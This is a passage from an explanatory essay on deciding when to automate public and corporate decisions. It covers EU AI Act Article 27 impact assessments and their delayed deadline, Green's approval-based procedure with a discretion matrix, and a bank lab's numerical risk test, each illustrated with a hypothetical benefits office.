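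The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires such an institution to describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, and which groups of people the system may affect. The institution must identify specific risks of harm to those groups, describe its arrangements for human oversight, and explain what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to a supervisory authority, and update the assessment if the facts change.

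In July 2026, the European Union published an amending regulation that delayed this duty until 2 December 2027 for the systems Article 27 covers. Systems on the market or in use by that date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installed its software in November 2027 might therefore have almost three years before the rules applied to it.

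The amendment also lets institutions refer to, or reuse parts of, the assessments they already do under data protection law. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that some institutions may use this as a shortcut. Data protection assessments focus on personal data, and in practice often on security, but automation can harm people in other ways. For example, when a benefits office closes its counters, claimants lose the chance to be heard in person, even if the office protects their files carefully.

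Even a thorough assessment may overlook secondary values, because Article 27 concerns fundamental rights. An office might treat a hearing as a right, but it would have less reason to mention its officers' habit of forgiving a first late form. Institutions must also describe their human oversight but don't have to provide evidence that it works, which Green identifies as the central weakness of such policies. Nor does Article 27 require them to wait for anyone's approval. The duty has not yet taken effect, so there is no evidence of how well it protects anyone.

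### Deciding not to automate

Green proposes a stricter procedure, in which a government agency would have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for important decisions and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar rule for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must publish a report and get the city council's permission.

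The agency would first ask whether the use was unacceptable in principle, as some US cities have decided about police facial recognition. If not, it would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm counts as trustworthy only if it has passed open and rigorous tests, which should be stricter when mistakes would do more harm.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
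|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows it helps | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows it helps |

Green wants the agency to test any combination of people and software before adopting it, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it. By these criteria, the benefits office could let reliable software calculate payments but should leave decisions about late forms to its officers. However, somebody has to recognise which decisions require discretion, and managers who had read only the written rule might think that enforcing a deadline requires none.

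The alternatives to an algorithm also matter. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* contrasts organ allocation with bail. A court can refuse to jail people based on a prediction, especially one barely better than a coin toss. But a health service with too few organs must choose between deserving patients by some principle, so if it rejects one formula, it still has to find a fairer one.

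*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) sets out a numerical test for companies deciding which jobs to automate. The three researchers work at Santander's AI laboratory, but their method is not the bank's official policy. A job becomes a candidate for automation only if the net benefit is at least 15 per cent. The company then scores four risks from 0 to 1: loss of unwritten knowledge, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation, and damage to trust and morale. A score of 0.70 or more on any risk rules out full automation. In one invented example, a bank adviser who meets customers in person scores 0.90 for trust and morale, so software may assist the adviser but not replace them. A final check catches jobs with several moderate risks.

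The method makes a company consider losses that an ordinary estimate of savings would omit, but the result can depend on small differences in judgement. The risk of losing unwritten knowledge is

0.4 × (1 − *κ*) + 0.3 × *I* + 0.3 × *M*,

where *κ* is how easily the company could write the knowledge down, *I* is how hard the loss would be to reverse, and *M* is how much the knowledge matters. Suppose managers in the benefits office set both *I* and *M* at 0.8. If they think half of an officer's knowledge could be written down, the score is 0.68 and the job passes. If they think only two-fifths could be, the score is 0.72 and the office keeps the officer.

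Experts at the laboratory agreed on the weights among themselves, and the team has tried the method only on simplified job profiles. Nobody has yet shown that companies that use it keep more of their customers' trust. Caetano and colleagues also warn that organisations often have an incentive to underestimate risk. A manager who has promised savings could get the desired answer by slightly overestimating how much officers can write down.

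Keeping people in charge also preserves their faults, including prejudice and inconsistency. But Green points out that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform itself in other ways. The benefits office, for instance, could write clearer forms so that fewer claimants miss the deadline.
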